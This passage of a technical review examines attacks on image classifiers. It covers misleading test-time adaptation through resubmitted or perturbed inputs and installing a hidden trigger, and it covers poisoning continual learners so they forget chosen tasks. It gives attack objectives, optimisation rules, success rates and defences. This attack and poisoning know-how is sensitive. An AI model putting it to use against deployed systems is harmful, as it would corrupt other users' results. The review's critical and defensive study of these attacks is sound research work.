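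These averages show serious damage but not total collapse, because a model that gave the same answer to every CIFAR-10-C image would have an average class error of 90%.

In further tests on a simple baseline, the attack also worked with snow, JPEG compression, motion blur and altered contrast, so the result doesn't depend on impulse noise. The attack raised the error at every batch size from 8 to 256, with little further increase above 64.

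### Which design choices matter

To find the cause, Hoang and colleagues varied one component of the baseline at a time and tested each change on CIFAR-10-C. The baseline resembles CoTTA but updates only the scales and shifts in the batch normalisation layers.

The baseline resisted the attack well with entropy minimisation and with another loss that uses no altered copies. It was most vulnerable with cross-entropy on altered copies, and RMT's loss fell in between. Stronger augmentation made the damage worse. Of the five augmentation settings, the weakest rotates images by at most one degree and the strongest, which is normally used, by up to 15.

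The attack was more effective when the pseudo-labels came from the student rather than the teacher. This may help explain CoTTA's resilience, since CoTTA uses the teacher's labels, while RMT, ROID, RoTTA and TRIBE use the student's.

Slower updates reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. However, as in the tests by Su and colleagues, the attack was too short to show what would eventually happen to a teacher that updates very slowly.

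Results on long streams without an attacker suggest that a moving-average teacher would only delay the damage. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested CoTTA's consistency loss, without random restoration, over 20 passes through ImageNet-C. Average accuracy was 7.9% with a moving-average teacher and 31.3% with a teacher whose weights never changed, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. A fixed teacher's labels can't deteriorate, but the teacher also never corrects its original mistakes, so a RIP attacker could keep resubmitting the images it gets wrong.

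Hoang and colleagues also tried three defences that keep the model close to its original state: replaying training data, aligning features with those of the original classes, and averaging the current weights with the original ones. All three helped, but none removed the risk.

They conclude that RIP can succeed only if the system uses random augmentation, but their own results don't fully support this. EATA doesn't train on augmented copies, yet its error on CIFAR-100-C rises from 29.3% to 42.5%, a larger increase than RMT's or CoTTA's. Augmentation makes the attack more damaging in the baseline, but removing it doesn't guarantee safety.

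### Why augmentation helps against one attack and hurts against another

This attack relies on a different kind of error from the one Su and colleagues studied, so these results don't necessarily contradict their finding that augmentation greatly reduced the harm from poisoned images.

The attacks by Su and colleagues depend on a finely tuned pattern of pixels. Random alterations disturb that pattern, so the model often labels the altered copies correctly. In Koziak and Guo's example, the model mislabels an attacked picture of a horse but recognises the horse in the smoothed copies. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) also says that augmentation smooths out adversarial noise when a model trains on its own labels.

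A RIP attacker uses images that the model misclassifies on its own, so they contain no delicate pattern for augmentation to disturb. An augmented copy is likely to get the same wrong prediction as the original, or to be given the original's label directly. Augmentation then gives the system more examples of the mistake.

Resubmission alone doesn't explain the difference. *SEVA* (2025) found that repeated training on the same test images speeds up collapse, and that augmentation makes the training more stable. It didn't select images for being misclassified, so many of the labels that augmentation spread were presumably correct. This explanation fits the published results, but testing it directly would require running both attacks on the same system, with and without augmentation.

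### What the attacker has to control

RIP's main limit is that the attacker must occupy the input stream for a long time, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. Five hundred batches of 64 amount to 32,000 submissions, with no other users' images in between. Su and colleagues rule out such a monopoly in their conditions for a realistic attack. On a shared service, correctly labelled dog images from other users would pull the boundary back, much as benign inputs repaired the damage in Cong and colleagues' experiments. The RIP tests don't show what share of the stream the attacker needs.

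The comparison with an ordinary stream also doesn't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of class skew. A batch of errors from one victim class is heavily skewed towards that class, which can disrupt adaptation even when nobody selects for mistakes. The losses without augmentation held up well against the same attack, so the skew is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A control with correctly and incorrectly classified pictures from one class would show how much the skew contributes.

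The images are unaltered, so a detector that looks for adversarial noise won't find any. An operator could still look for repeated images or for a class that is disappearing from the predictions. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* similarly notes that attacks on whole classes produce an unusual distribution of predicted labels, which an operator can spot without knowing the true labels.

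### The same failure without an attacker

Ordinary users could cause this kind of harm by accident, because someone who gets a wrong answer may submit the same photograph again, perhaps several times. Hoang and colleagues mention this risk but don't measure it. A few retries among thousands of other inputs would have far less effect than their attack.

There is better evidence that models can collapse when the same conditions keep returning, as they do for a surveillance camera running day and night. In their earlier paper, Hoang and colleagues ran adaptation methods through CIFAR-10-C 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% for the frozen model. By then it labeled almost every animal a deer and vehicles generally as airplanes. Classes with similar features in the original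 model were the most likely to merge. PeTTA's error stayed between 22% and 25%, so a method can be stable on a long natural stream and still be vulnerable to RIP.

*RDumb*, which introduced a benchmark of continually changing corruptions, found that all but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapts. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no such decline in a stream of 256 batches. TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. That stream may have been too short to show a decline, since RoTTA's error had barely changed after two passes through CIFAR-10-C.

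Restoring the original weights undoes a collapse, and *RDumb* proposed doing so at regular intervals. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead resets the model when a batch's predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than the running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. A RIP attacker's one-sided batches could raise this concentration before the model has collapsed, and might therefore force needless resets.

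*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a check that depends less directly on the latest inputs. The system periodically reclassifies a stored bank of items and measures the largest share that the model assigns to any one class. An attacker who controls the current batch can change this measure only by changing the model or the bank's contents.

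## Installing a hidden trigger through test inputs alone

An operator can notice an attack on a whole class from the predicted labels alone. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Phuc Duc Nguyen and Quang Duc Nguyen, May 2026, revised October 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid such detection. The attacker picks a target label and a visible trigger, then tries to make the model give that label to any picture with the trigger while keeping the mix of labels on all other pictures normal. The attacker only submits pictures to a classifier that adapts, and never touches the training data or the weights.

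### Why an attack on a whole class stands out

If an attacker makes a model read every stop sign as a "go" sign, the model almost never predicts "stop" and predicts "go" far too often. The effect also spreads, because pushing some pictures in a shared batch towards a label tends to push similar pictures towards it too.

Nguyen and Nguyen measure this distortion as the KL divergence between the label frequencies with and without the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, an attack by Rifat and colleagues caused a divergence of more than 0.03, while the new attack caused about 0.006. If the ten labels normally appear equally often and only the target label gains, a divergence of 0.03 raises its share from 10% to about 18%, and 0.006 raises it to about 13%.

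### Rehearsing on simulated batches

The attacker knows the initial weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's pictures, so they simulate the attack on the initial model with their own pictures. In each round, they randomly divide these pictures into three groups. Group V represents the victims and receives the trigger. Group B represents ordinary users and stays unaltered. Group S, about half the batch, receives small pixel changes, which the attacker improves from round to round. Because the groups are redrawn each round, the pixel changes have to work in many different batches.

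The attacker tries to reduce two losses:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \ell(\hat V, y_{\text{target}}), \qquad L_{\text{stealth}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(B\mid V,S)\,\|\,p(B\mid \hat V,\hat S)\big)$$

Hats mark pictures that have the trigger or the pixel changes added, ℓ is the cross-entropy, and p(B | V, S) is the model's predictions on B when V and S are in the same batch. The attack loss is low when the model gives the stand-in victims the target label. The stealth loss is low when the model's predictions on the ordinary pictures don't change. The stealth loss is stricter than a requirement to keep the label frequencies steady, because it penalises a change to any single prediction.

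As in Wu and colleagues' attack, the altered pictures affect the others through the shared batch normalisation statistics. They shift the mean and variance in each layer so that the later layers process a picture with the trigger much as they would one from the target class. The rehearsal also leaves out the operator's gradient step, as Wu and colleagues' shortcut did.

### Why success gets priority over stealth

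The gradients of the two losses had a negative cosine similarity in 99.9% of the iterations, so a small step that reduced one loss increased the other. This is unsurprising because a distortion of the shared statistics that moves the triggered pictures also moves the ordinary ones.

Simply adding the gradients can stall the attack. Let the attack gradient be a = (1, 0) and the stealth gradient c = (−1.2, 0.9), which have a cosine of −0.8. Their sum is (−0.2, 0.9), and a step in that direction makes the attack slightly worse. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that a failed attack is worthless however stealthy it is. Their rule therefore starts from a and lets the stealth gradient adjust it by at most a fraction γ of its length, which guarantees that the final direction d satisfies

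$$a^\top d \ge (1-\gamma)\,\|a\|^2$$

The experiments use γ = 0.5, so to a first approximation, every step reduces the attacker's loss by at least half as much as a step along the attack gradient alone would. This guarantee covers only the loss on simulated batches, and the proof leaves out the limit on pixel changes.

The rule also limits movement from the attack gradient towards the stealth gradient, and this limit tightens as the two disagree more. With the CIFAR settings and a cosine of −0.8 between the two gradients, the limit in that direction shrinks from 50% to about 11% of the attack gradient's length. With the setting chosen for ImageNet-C, this extra restriction is negligible.

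The table compares several rules for TENT on CIFAR-10-C. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered pictures that get the target label.

| Attacker's rule | Attack success rate | Accuracy on benign pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9 | 74.3 |
| Attack loss only | 99.3 | 32.2 |
| Sum of both losses | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| Same limit in every direction | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Tighter limit towards stealth | 89.6 | 42.9 |

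Compared with applying the same limit in every direction, the full rule raises attack success by seven points and lowers benign accuracy by seven points, so it mostly trades one for the other.

### Success by dataset and adaptation method

In the main tests, each batch of 200 pictures held 100 altered by the attacker and 100 from other users, about nine of which carried the trigger. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range. The trigger was either a faint pattern of stripes over the whole picture or a patch in each of its four corners. The CIFAR results cover all five levels of corruption, but the ImageNet-C results cover only the middle one. These are the attack success rates in per cent.

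| Benchmark | Trigger | TENT | RPL | EATA | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Stripes | 89.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patches | 79.3 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Stripes | 66.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patches | 88.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-C | Stripes | 96.8 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Patches | 92.3 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 89.2 |

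The average is 88%. Without the attacker's pictures, the trigger alone produced the target label in less than 4% of cases.

The attack's success also depends on the network. The CIFAR figures come from a ResNet-32, and with a ResNet-50 the success rate for stripes on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 41% with DeYO to 76% with SAR. The ResNet-32 is unusually fragile. Without adaptation it gets only 20.6% of CIFAR-10-C pictures right, averaged over all severities, whereas the frozen model in Su and colleagues' tests got 56.2% right at the highest severity. Because the ResNet-32 depends so heavily on recomputed statistics, it may be easier to mislead through them.

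Much of the attack's strength comes from simulating batches that contain the trigger. Rifat and colleagues' original attack never produced the target label on ImageNet-C. When Nguyen and Nguyen used its loss in their simulated batches, it succeeded against TENT in 92.1% of cases with stripes as the trigger, close to the 96.8% for their own attack.

The success rate falls quickly when the attacker supplies less of the batch. The next table gives percentages for stripes on CIFAR-10-C.

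| Attacker's share of the batch | Success, TENT | Success, SAR | Benign accuracy, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.6 | 95.9 | 42.9 |
| 40 | 60.9 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| 30 | 34.2 | 42.9 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 75.7 |

In rehearsals, the attacker normally assumes they will hold 40 to 60% of the batch, so an attacker who prepared for a smaller share might do better than the lower rows suggest. With smaller pixel changes of 8/255, the attack on TENT still succeeded in 73.1% of cases, and benign accuracy rose to 59.2%.

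### Normal label frequencies can hide many wrong answers

The attack keeps the label frequencies close to normal but changes many individual predictions. Under TENT with the stripe trigger, accuracy on benign pictures fell as follows, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Frozen model | TENT, no attack | TENT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.6 | 74.3 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 11.1 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
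| ImageNet-C | 37.5 | 49.1 | 31.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the attacked model misclassifies at least 40% of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly. If it calls some cats dogs and about as many dogs cats, the number of pictures assigned to each class barely changes. On ImageNet-C, the attacked model is less accurate than one that never adapts. The attack is therefore selective about which pictures get the target label, but it also harms other users. Wu and colleagues' stealthy attack did much less collateral damage, lowering accuracy by about two points, but its attacker had the current weights and could see the victim's picture.

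Nguyen and Nguyen concede that the drop in accuracy could reveal the attack, but reply that an operator without true labels can't measure it and that a hard batch could cause a similar drop. An operator can, however, add a few pictures whose labels are known. With 20 such pictures from CIFAR-10-C in a batch, the model would get about 15 right normally and about nine right under the full attack, and a few batches would confirm the difference. The check would be much less sensitive at an attacker share of 40%, where accuracy falls by only nine points.

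Label frequencies might also expose the attack more than the reported divergence suggests. The stealth goal covers only pictures without the trigger, but an operator counts every prediction. If eight of the nine triggered pictures get the target label, that label's share among the other users' 100 pictures rises from about 10% to 17%, nearly as much as in the conspicuous attack. The rise would be smaller if fewer pictures contained the trigger.

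### Is it a backdoor?

An ordinary backdoor is stored in the model, so the model responds to the trigger even if the attacker has no further involvement. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who install backdoors by poisoning the training data or altering the weights, and notes that backdoors written into the weights can survive further training.

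The experiments on test-time adaptation show a weaker effect, which Nguyen and Nguyen call "backdoor-like". They list as a limitation that triggered pictures must be in the same batch as the attacker's altered ones. In their derivation, the effect comes from the statistics of that batch, which don't carry over to the next one.

TENT's gradient steps could still make some of the effect persist, because they reinforce the target label on triggered pictures that have just received it. The paper doesn't measure whether repeated attacks build up a lasting response this way, so "backdoor" is too strong a word for what the attack has achieved so far. Researchers could test for a lasting response by attacking a model for many batches, stopping, and then submitting triggered pictures in otherwise benign batches. A second test, on a system that recomputes statistics but never updates its weights, would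 show whether the attack needs learning.

### What the attacker has to control

The attacker prepares everything in advance and doesn't need the service's replies, so hiding probabilities or otherwise limiting the detail in those replies wouldn't help. Filling half of the victim's batch is the difficult part. If the service groups inputs at random, the attacker must send as many pictures as all other users combined, and even a 40% share requires two thirds as many. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest flooding the service or influencing how it schedules requests, but they didn't test the attack with realistic queues.

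The attacker must also get the trigger into the victim's picture without handling that picture. The paper proposes either a physical mark that the victim's camera records or a digital change made before the picture reaches the service. The experiments add the trigger digitally, always in the same place. A sticker on a road sign would vary in size, angle and position, so these results don't show that one would work. A mark on the camera's lens, or an app that stamps each upload, is closer to the tested setup.

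Someone who controls such an app may have easier options. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack in which a wrapper around a deployed model transforms its inputs to bring out biases the model already has, so the attacker doesn't have to install a trigger. An attacker who can alter every picture sent to the service could try this even on a frozen model. Attacking the adaptation makes more sense when the attacker can add only a fixed, simple mark, which would have no effect by itself.

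### Defences and detectors

Entropy filters fail because the altered pictures have even lower entropy than benign ones, so EATA and SAR accept them as reliable. The paper's other tests on CIFAR-10-C reduced the attack's success rate by varying amounts:

- Against MedBN, the attack succeeded in 72 to 84% of cases, depending on the method and trigger, which was 5 to 16 points less than without it.
- Februus, a defence that tries to clean triggers out of each picture, cut the success rate for patches from 79.3% to 51.5% with TENT and from 93.3% to 66.5% with SAR.
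- Against CoTTA, the attack succeeded in only about 13% of cases, but this rose to 41% when the attacker used blurred, cropped and flipped versions of the altered pictures.

Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the MedBN result to gradient masking, but the attacker controls half the batch in their test, and the median's guarantee no longer applies at that level. A test in which the attacker controls 20 or 30% of the batch would better measure how well MedBN works when the attacker is in the minority.

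They attribute CoTTA's resistance to its slowly changing weights. But slow weights alone don't protect a model that still normalises with the current batch's statistics. When CoTTA averages its predictions over altered copies of an image, the averaging may also weaken the attacker's pixel changes. The attack partly recovers when the attacker uses blurred and cropped images, which fits the averaging explanation at least as well as the slow-weights one.

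Koziak and Guo released their defence, SAFER, in June 2026, but tested it only on pictures without triggers. It may also be vulnerable here because it makes a single choice for the whole batch about which version to discard. An attacker who supplies half the batch could therefore influence that choice for other users.

Nguyen and Nguyen leave monitors that follow changes over time to future work. Several such monitors already exist, all of them older than the attack:

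- *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) converts each prediction's entropy into a rank between 0 and 1 among the entropies on the original data, and tests whether the ranks still average 0.5. The attacker's unusually confident pictures would lower that average, but corrupted benign pictures tend to raise it, so the two might partly cancel out.
- *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raises an alarm when the estimated error grows too large. It needs no labels to run, but relies on a stand-in for the true error, and checking that stand-in takes labelled data. Its alarms can also come too late for uses where a delay is costly.
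- *RDumb++*, a 2026 extension of the *RDumb* method, compares entropy with its recent average and moves the model back towards its initial weights after a sharp change. A reset would remove anything the model had learned from the attacker, but it would also restore the very weights on which the attacker rehearsed.

An operator could take the simpler precaution of processing each account's pictures separately, so that an attacker's pictures never share a batch with another user's. The attack could then work only through changes it leaves in the model's weights. Separate processing would be less efficient, and less accurate for users who send only a few pictures.

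## Making a continual learner forget a chosen task

In continual learning, an attacker who supplies labelled training data can damage what the model learned earlier. Suppose a company trains its model on one supplier's data this month and another's next month. The second supplier never touches the first one's data, but training on the new data changes weights that both tasks share.

Targeted forgetting means making a model lose accuracy on one chosen old task but not on the others, so that nobody suspects the new data. The early experiments, from 2020 to 2023, mostly used small networks and MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Researchers turn MNIST into a sequence of five tasks. In permuted MNIST, each task has its own fixed shuffling of the pixels, and in rotation MNIST, each task has its own rotation angle for the digits. In split MNIST, each task contains only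 two digits, starting with 0 and 1. The attacker usually targets Task 1.

### Wrong answers that need a trigger

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked a small network protected by elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They took 1% of the training images for a later task, added a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner, and gave them a false label. In permuted MNIST, that label was always 0. The network then minimised

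$$L_{\text{total}} = \ell(X_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{true}}) + \ell(X_{\text{trigger}}, y_{\text{false}}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2$$

where the first term is the loss on the new task, the second is the loss on the mislabelled images, and the third is EWC's penalty for moving important weights. The attacker needs no access to the model, but must be able to add examples to later training data and put the square on test images.

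The table gives accuracy on Task 1 in per cent. In the last three columns, 10%, 25% and 50% of the Task 1 test images carried the square, respectively.

| Benchmark, poisoned tasks | No attack | Attacked, no squares | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted, Tasks 2–5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| Permuted, Tasks 4–5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| Permuted, Task 5 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 91.4 |
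| Split, Tasks 2–5 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 76.1 |
| Split, Tasks 4–5 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 94.5 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Split, Task 5 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

The network has not forgotten Task 1, since its accuracy on images without the square stays at about 98% in five of the six rows and drops by less than two points in the sixth. The falling figures in the other columns are averages over images with and without the square. In the first row, if accuracy on the unmarked half of the test set is still 98.0%, accuracy on the marked half must be about 39% to give 68.6% overall. The same calculation for the 10% and 25% columns gives 38% and 39%.

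The attacker controls how many test images carry the square, which Umer and colleagues describe as controlling the amount of forgetting. Their other term, "false memory", fits better than "forgetting" because the network has learned something false about the square while retaining what it had learned about digits.

With 1% poison in a single task, accuracy on marked images falls to about 54% on split MNIST, little better than guessing between two digits. On permuted MNIST, however, the network still gets about 85% of marked images right unless the attacker also poisons earlier tasks. Accuracy on the other tasks drops only slightly. In the first row's attack, it fell from 97.6% to 97.4% on Task 2 and from 96.3% to 94.8% on Task 5.

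EWC can't prevent this because it protects a weight only if the old task depended on it. In ordinary MNIST images, the lower right corner is almost always black, so those pixels have a value of zero. The weights attached to them had no effect on Task 1, so their importance F_i is close to zero and the poisoned task can change them freely. Umer and colleagues point out that EWC then protects the false association just as it would a correct one. They also write that the network will not forget it over time, but they didn't test this, because all three versions of their attack poison the last task and no clean training follows.

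### A fainter trigger, and learners that use replay

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the square with a frame, invisible to people, around the digit. The frame raises black pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale where white is 1. They tested it on EWC, its variant online EWC, and synaptic intelligence (SI), which also penalises changes to important weights but measures importance differently. They also attacked two learners that use generative replay, one of which adds distillation, learning from an earlier model's full set of probabilities.

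Generative replay keeps training the classifier on generated Task 1 images, so the attacker needs stronger poison. Umer and Polikar took real Task 1 images, added the frame and a false label, and hid them among the training data for later tasks. This attack therefore requires some Task 1 data. The replayed images don't contradict the poison, because they show digits without the frame. The classifier can fit both by labeling clean digits correctly and every framed digit as 0.

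The table shows accuracy on rotation MNIST in per cent, with 1% poison in every task except the first.

| Learner | Task 1, no attack | Task 1, attacked | Tasks 2–5, no attack | Tasks 2–5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2 | 9.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Online EWC | 87.1 | 9.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| SI | 88.3 | 11.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Generative replay | 95.5 | 11.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 96.8 | 10.5 | 98.1 | 98.2 |

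For Task 1 under attack, every test image except the zeros carried the frame. About 10% of the digits are zeros, so an accuracy near 10% means the models classified nearly every framed digit as a 0. The paper doesn't report the attacked models' accuracy on Task 1 images without the frame. The results for Tasks 2–5, whose test images had no frame, suggest that the models could still classify clean digits correctly, as in the earlier study.

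On split MNIST, the researchers attacked only the replay learners, because the weight-penalty methods already failed there without an attack. The attack cut plain generative replay's accuracy on Task 1 from 96.1% to 44.9%, which is again roughly the share of zeros in the task, though this task has only two digits.

### Real forgetting through altered pictures of a new task

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, made models fail on unmarked images from an old task. Their attacker alters the training images for the fifth and last task but leaves the labels correct. This requires far more access than planting a trigger, since the attacker has the data for all five tasks, the model's weights after the fourth task, and the penalty the learner uses.

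A second network produces the noise for each image, and the attacker trains it by repeating two steps. First, they train a copy of the victim's model on the altered images, with the victim's own penalty, and record its weights along the way. Then, from each recorded point, they take one more trial step on altered images, measure how well the resulting model does on the old task, and adjust the noise to make it do worse. With θ′ as the weights after the trial step, the noise network maximises

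$$\ell(X_{\text{target}}, y_{\text{target}};\theta') - \sum_{k} D_k(\theta')$$

The first term is the loss on the target task. D_k measures how much the predictions on another old task k have changed from those before the attack, so the second term protects the tasks the attacker wants to leave alone.

These are the final accuracies on permuted MNIST, in per cent.

| Learner and attack | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
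|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no attack | 80.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| EWC, no attack | 90.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| EWC, random noise | 86.6 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| EWC, attack on Task 1 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| EWC, attack on Task 2 | 90.5 | 56.3 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| SI, no attack | 91.0 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| SI, attack on Task 1 | 51.9 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
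| SI, attack on Task 2 | 85.8 | 56.2 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 96.2 |

The attack leaves EWC 20 points worse on Task 1 than an unprotected network trained on clean data. Random noise does little harm, so the damage comes from the pattern in the attack's noise. The second term of the objective limits the harm to other tasks. When EWC was attacked without it, Tasks 2 to 4 lost an average of 7.2 points after the model had learned them. With it, they lost 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 when there was no attack.

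On split MNIST, the attack is weak and hard to confine to one task. It lowered EWC's accuracy on Task 1 from an already low 43.2% to 38.3%. With SI, an attack on Task 1 also lowered accuracy on Task 4 from 97.3% to 84.5% and raised it on Task 3 from 30.1% to 42.4%. Han and colleagues attribute this to digits with similar shapes, such as 1 and 7, which make their tasks depend on the same weights.

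### Imitating wrong labels with correct ones

A simpler way to make the model forget Task 1 is to train it on Task 1 images with wrong labels. An attacker can add such images to the data for a later task, but they are easy to spot. Someone checking a set of ships and trucks, for example, would notice aeroplanes labelled as cars.

Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, looked for images of ships and trucks, with correct labels, that would change the weights in the same way. A training step depends on the data only through the gradient, so two sets of images with the same gradient have the same effect on the model. PACOL (Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learners) alters images from the new task to solve

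$$\min_{X_{\text{adv}}}\ \text{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(X_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{new}}),\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell(X_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{wrong}})\Big)$$

where the first gradient comes from the altered images with their true labels and the second from old images with wrong labels. The distance is either the squared difference between the gradients or the negative cosine of the angle between them. Since a match at one set of weights may not hold after the model has moved on, the attacker repeats the search at several points in a simulated training run.

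The attacker needs some data from the target task to compute the second gradient. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the model's current weights. Liu and Ditzler call their other two versions grey-box and black-box, but both are grey-box by this report's definitions. Both prepare the images on a surrogate model, which has the victim's architecture in one version and a different architecture in the other.

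The table gives accuracy on Task 1 when 5% of the training data for Tasks 4 and 5 is poisoned. Split SVHN uses digits from photographs of house numbers, with two digit classes per task.

| Learner and benchmark | No attack | Label flipping | PACOL, current weights | PACOL, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotation MNIST | 63.2 | 33.0 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Online EWC, rotation MNIST | 64.8 | 32.4 | 52.3 | 59.2 |
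| SI, rotation MNIST | 54.5 | 21.4 | 42.4 | 47.0 |
| Generative replay, rotation MNIST | 93.3 | 16.5 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 4.3 | 65.7 | 63.7 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 71.0 | 14.7 | 59.8 | 58.8 |

PACOL does much less damage than label flipping, presumably because small changes to the wrong images cannot reproduce the gradient exactly. With 1% poison, its effect on EWC is within the margin of error. On Split CIFAR-10, 1% poison lowered Task 1 accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%, and label flipping did no more damage. The other tasks mostly keep their accuracy, though Task 2 fell from 64.3% to 58.1% in the white-box attack on SI.

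Label flipping also seems to teach the model wrong labels more than it makes the model forget the task. If the split MNIST model chooses between two digits, forgetting them would still leave it right about half the time. Its 4.3% accuracy suggests that it can still tell a 0 from a 1 but has swapped their labels.

PACOL's advantage is that its images are harder to catch. Liu and Ditzler put 1% poison in a new task and let several standard outlier filters each discard 5% of the data, so a filter that picked at random would remove about 5% of the poison. On two digits from rotation MNIST, a filter that discards the images furthest from their class average removed 98.5% of the flipped images and 7.8% of PACOL's. But on Split CIFAR-10, a one-class support vector machine filtering on the network's internal features caught 57.7% of PACOL's images and 52.9% of the flipped ones, though a developer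 would not know in advance which filter to choose.

### Rebuilding the data that the attacker lacks

Companies often delete old training data or may not share it, which would stop an attacker who needs samples of the old task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes that need by reconstructing rough substitutes from the model itself. The attacker has the current weights and the data for the next task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which method the developer uses to protect against forgetting.

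The reconstruction is called model inversion. For each old task, the attacker picks a label y and searches for an image x to which the model gives that label:

$$\min_x\ \ell(x,y;\theta) + R(x) + \alpha\sum_l\Big(\|\mu_l(x)-m_l\|^2 + \|\sigma_l^2(x)-v_l\|^2\Big)$$

Many meaningless patterns would get the right label, so the other two terms steer the search towards realistic images. R(x) penalises speckle and extreme pixel values. The last term uses the mean m_l and variance v_l that each batch normalisation layer stored during training. These summarise the deleted data, and the attacker looks for a group of images with matching statistics.

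The attack works about as well with reconstructed images as with real old data. In a test with EWC on CIFAR-100, accuracy on old tasks dropped by 28 to 29 points with either one, compared with 5.2 points without an attack. Without the two terms that favour realistic images, the drop was still 23.6 points.

The attacker then adds noise δ to the new task's images, with each pixel changing by at most ε. Let θ′(δ) be the weights after training on the noisy images. The attacker maximises

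$$\sum_{\text{old tasks } t}\ell(\hat X_t,\hat y_t;\theta'(\delta)) - \eta\,\ell(X_{\text{new}},y_{\text{new}};\theta'(\delta))$$

where the hats mark reconstructed images and labels. Computing θ′ exactly would mean differentiating through a whole training run, so the attacker models a single training step. Abbasi and colleagues call the attack reckless when η is zero, because it then ignores the new task. With a positive η it is cautious and tries to keep accuracy on the new task high enough to avoid suspicion.

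The five learners tested all penalise changes to important weights and use the ResNet-18 network. Each cell in the table gives the average change in accuracy on old tasks since the model learned them, in percentage points, followed by the accuracy on the new task in brackets. The benchmark is CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, and ε is 0.3 of the brightness range.

| Learner | No attack | Random noise | Reckless attack | Cautious attack |
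|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 (68.3) | −12.2 (57.5) | −29.1 (25.5) | −24.7 (42.2) |
| AFEC | −2.9 (65.6) | −14.4 (52.4) | −24.6 (36.9) | −24.2 (49.0) |
| ANCL | −0.1 (81.5) | −3.6 (68.5) | −30.4 (44.3) | −6.2 (53.8) |
| MAS | −1.8 (62.6) | −9.6 (67.5) | −17.9 (45.0) | −22.8 (50.7) |
| RWALK | −6.0 (70.1) | −25.5 (48.8) | −21.6 (53.5) | −32.5 (47.0) |

The attack on EWC also worked on larger images. On miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy on old tasks fell by 34.4 points under the reckless attack, compared with 3.9 without an attack. When the noise was limited to 0.1, making it harder to see, accuracy fell by 23.1 points on miniImageNet and 12.6 on CIFAR-100.

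Heavy noise alone accounts for part of the damage at the higher limit. On CIFAR-100, random noise lowers RWALK's accuracy on old tasks more than the reckless attack does. The cautious attack lowers EWC's accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 42.2%, a drop that a developer who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would notice. Han and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy on the new task by less than two points, but on a much easier benchmark and with far more access.

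BrainWash also damages all the old tasks together. The attacker could try to target one of them by counting only its loss and preserving the predictions on the rest, as Han and colleagues do, but Abbasi and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why weight penalties and replay fall short

Training will still change an important weight if doing so lowers the loss on the new task by more than it raises the penalty. An attacker can design the new data so that harmful changes meet this condition.

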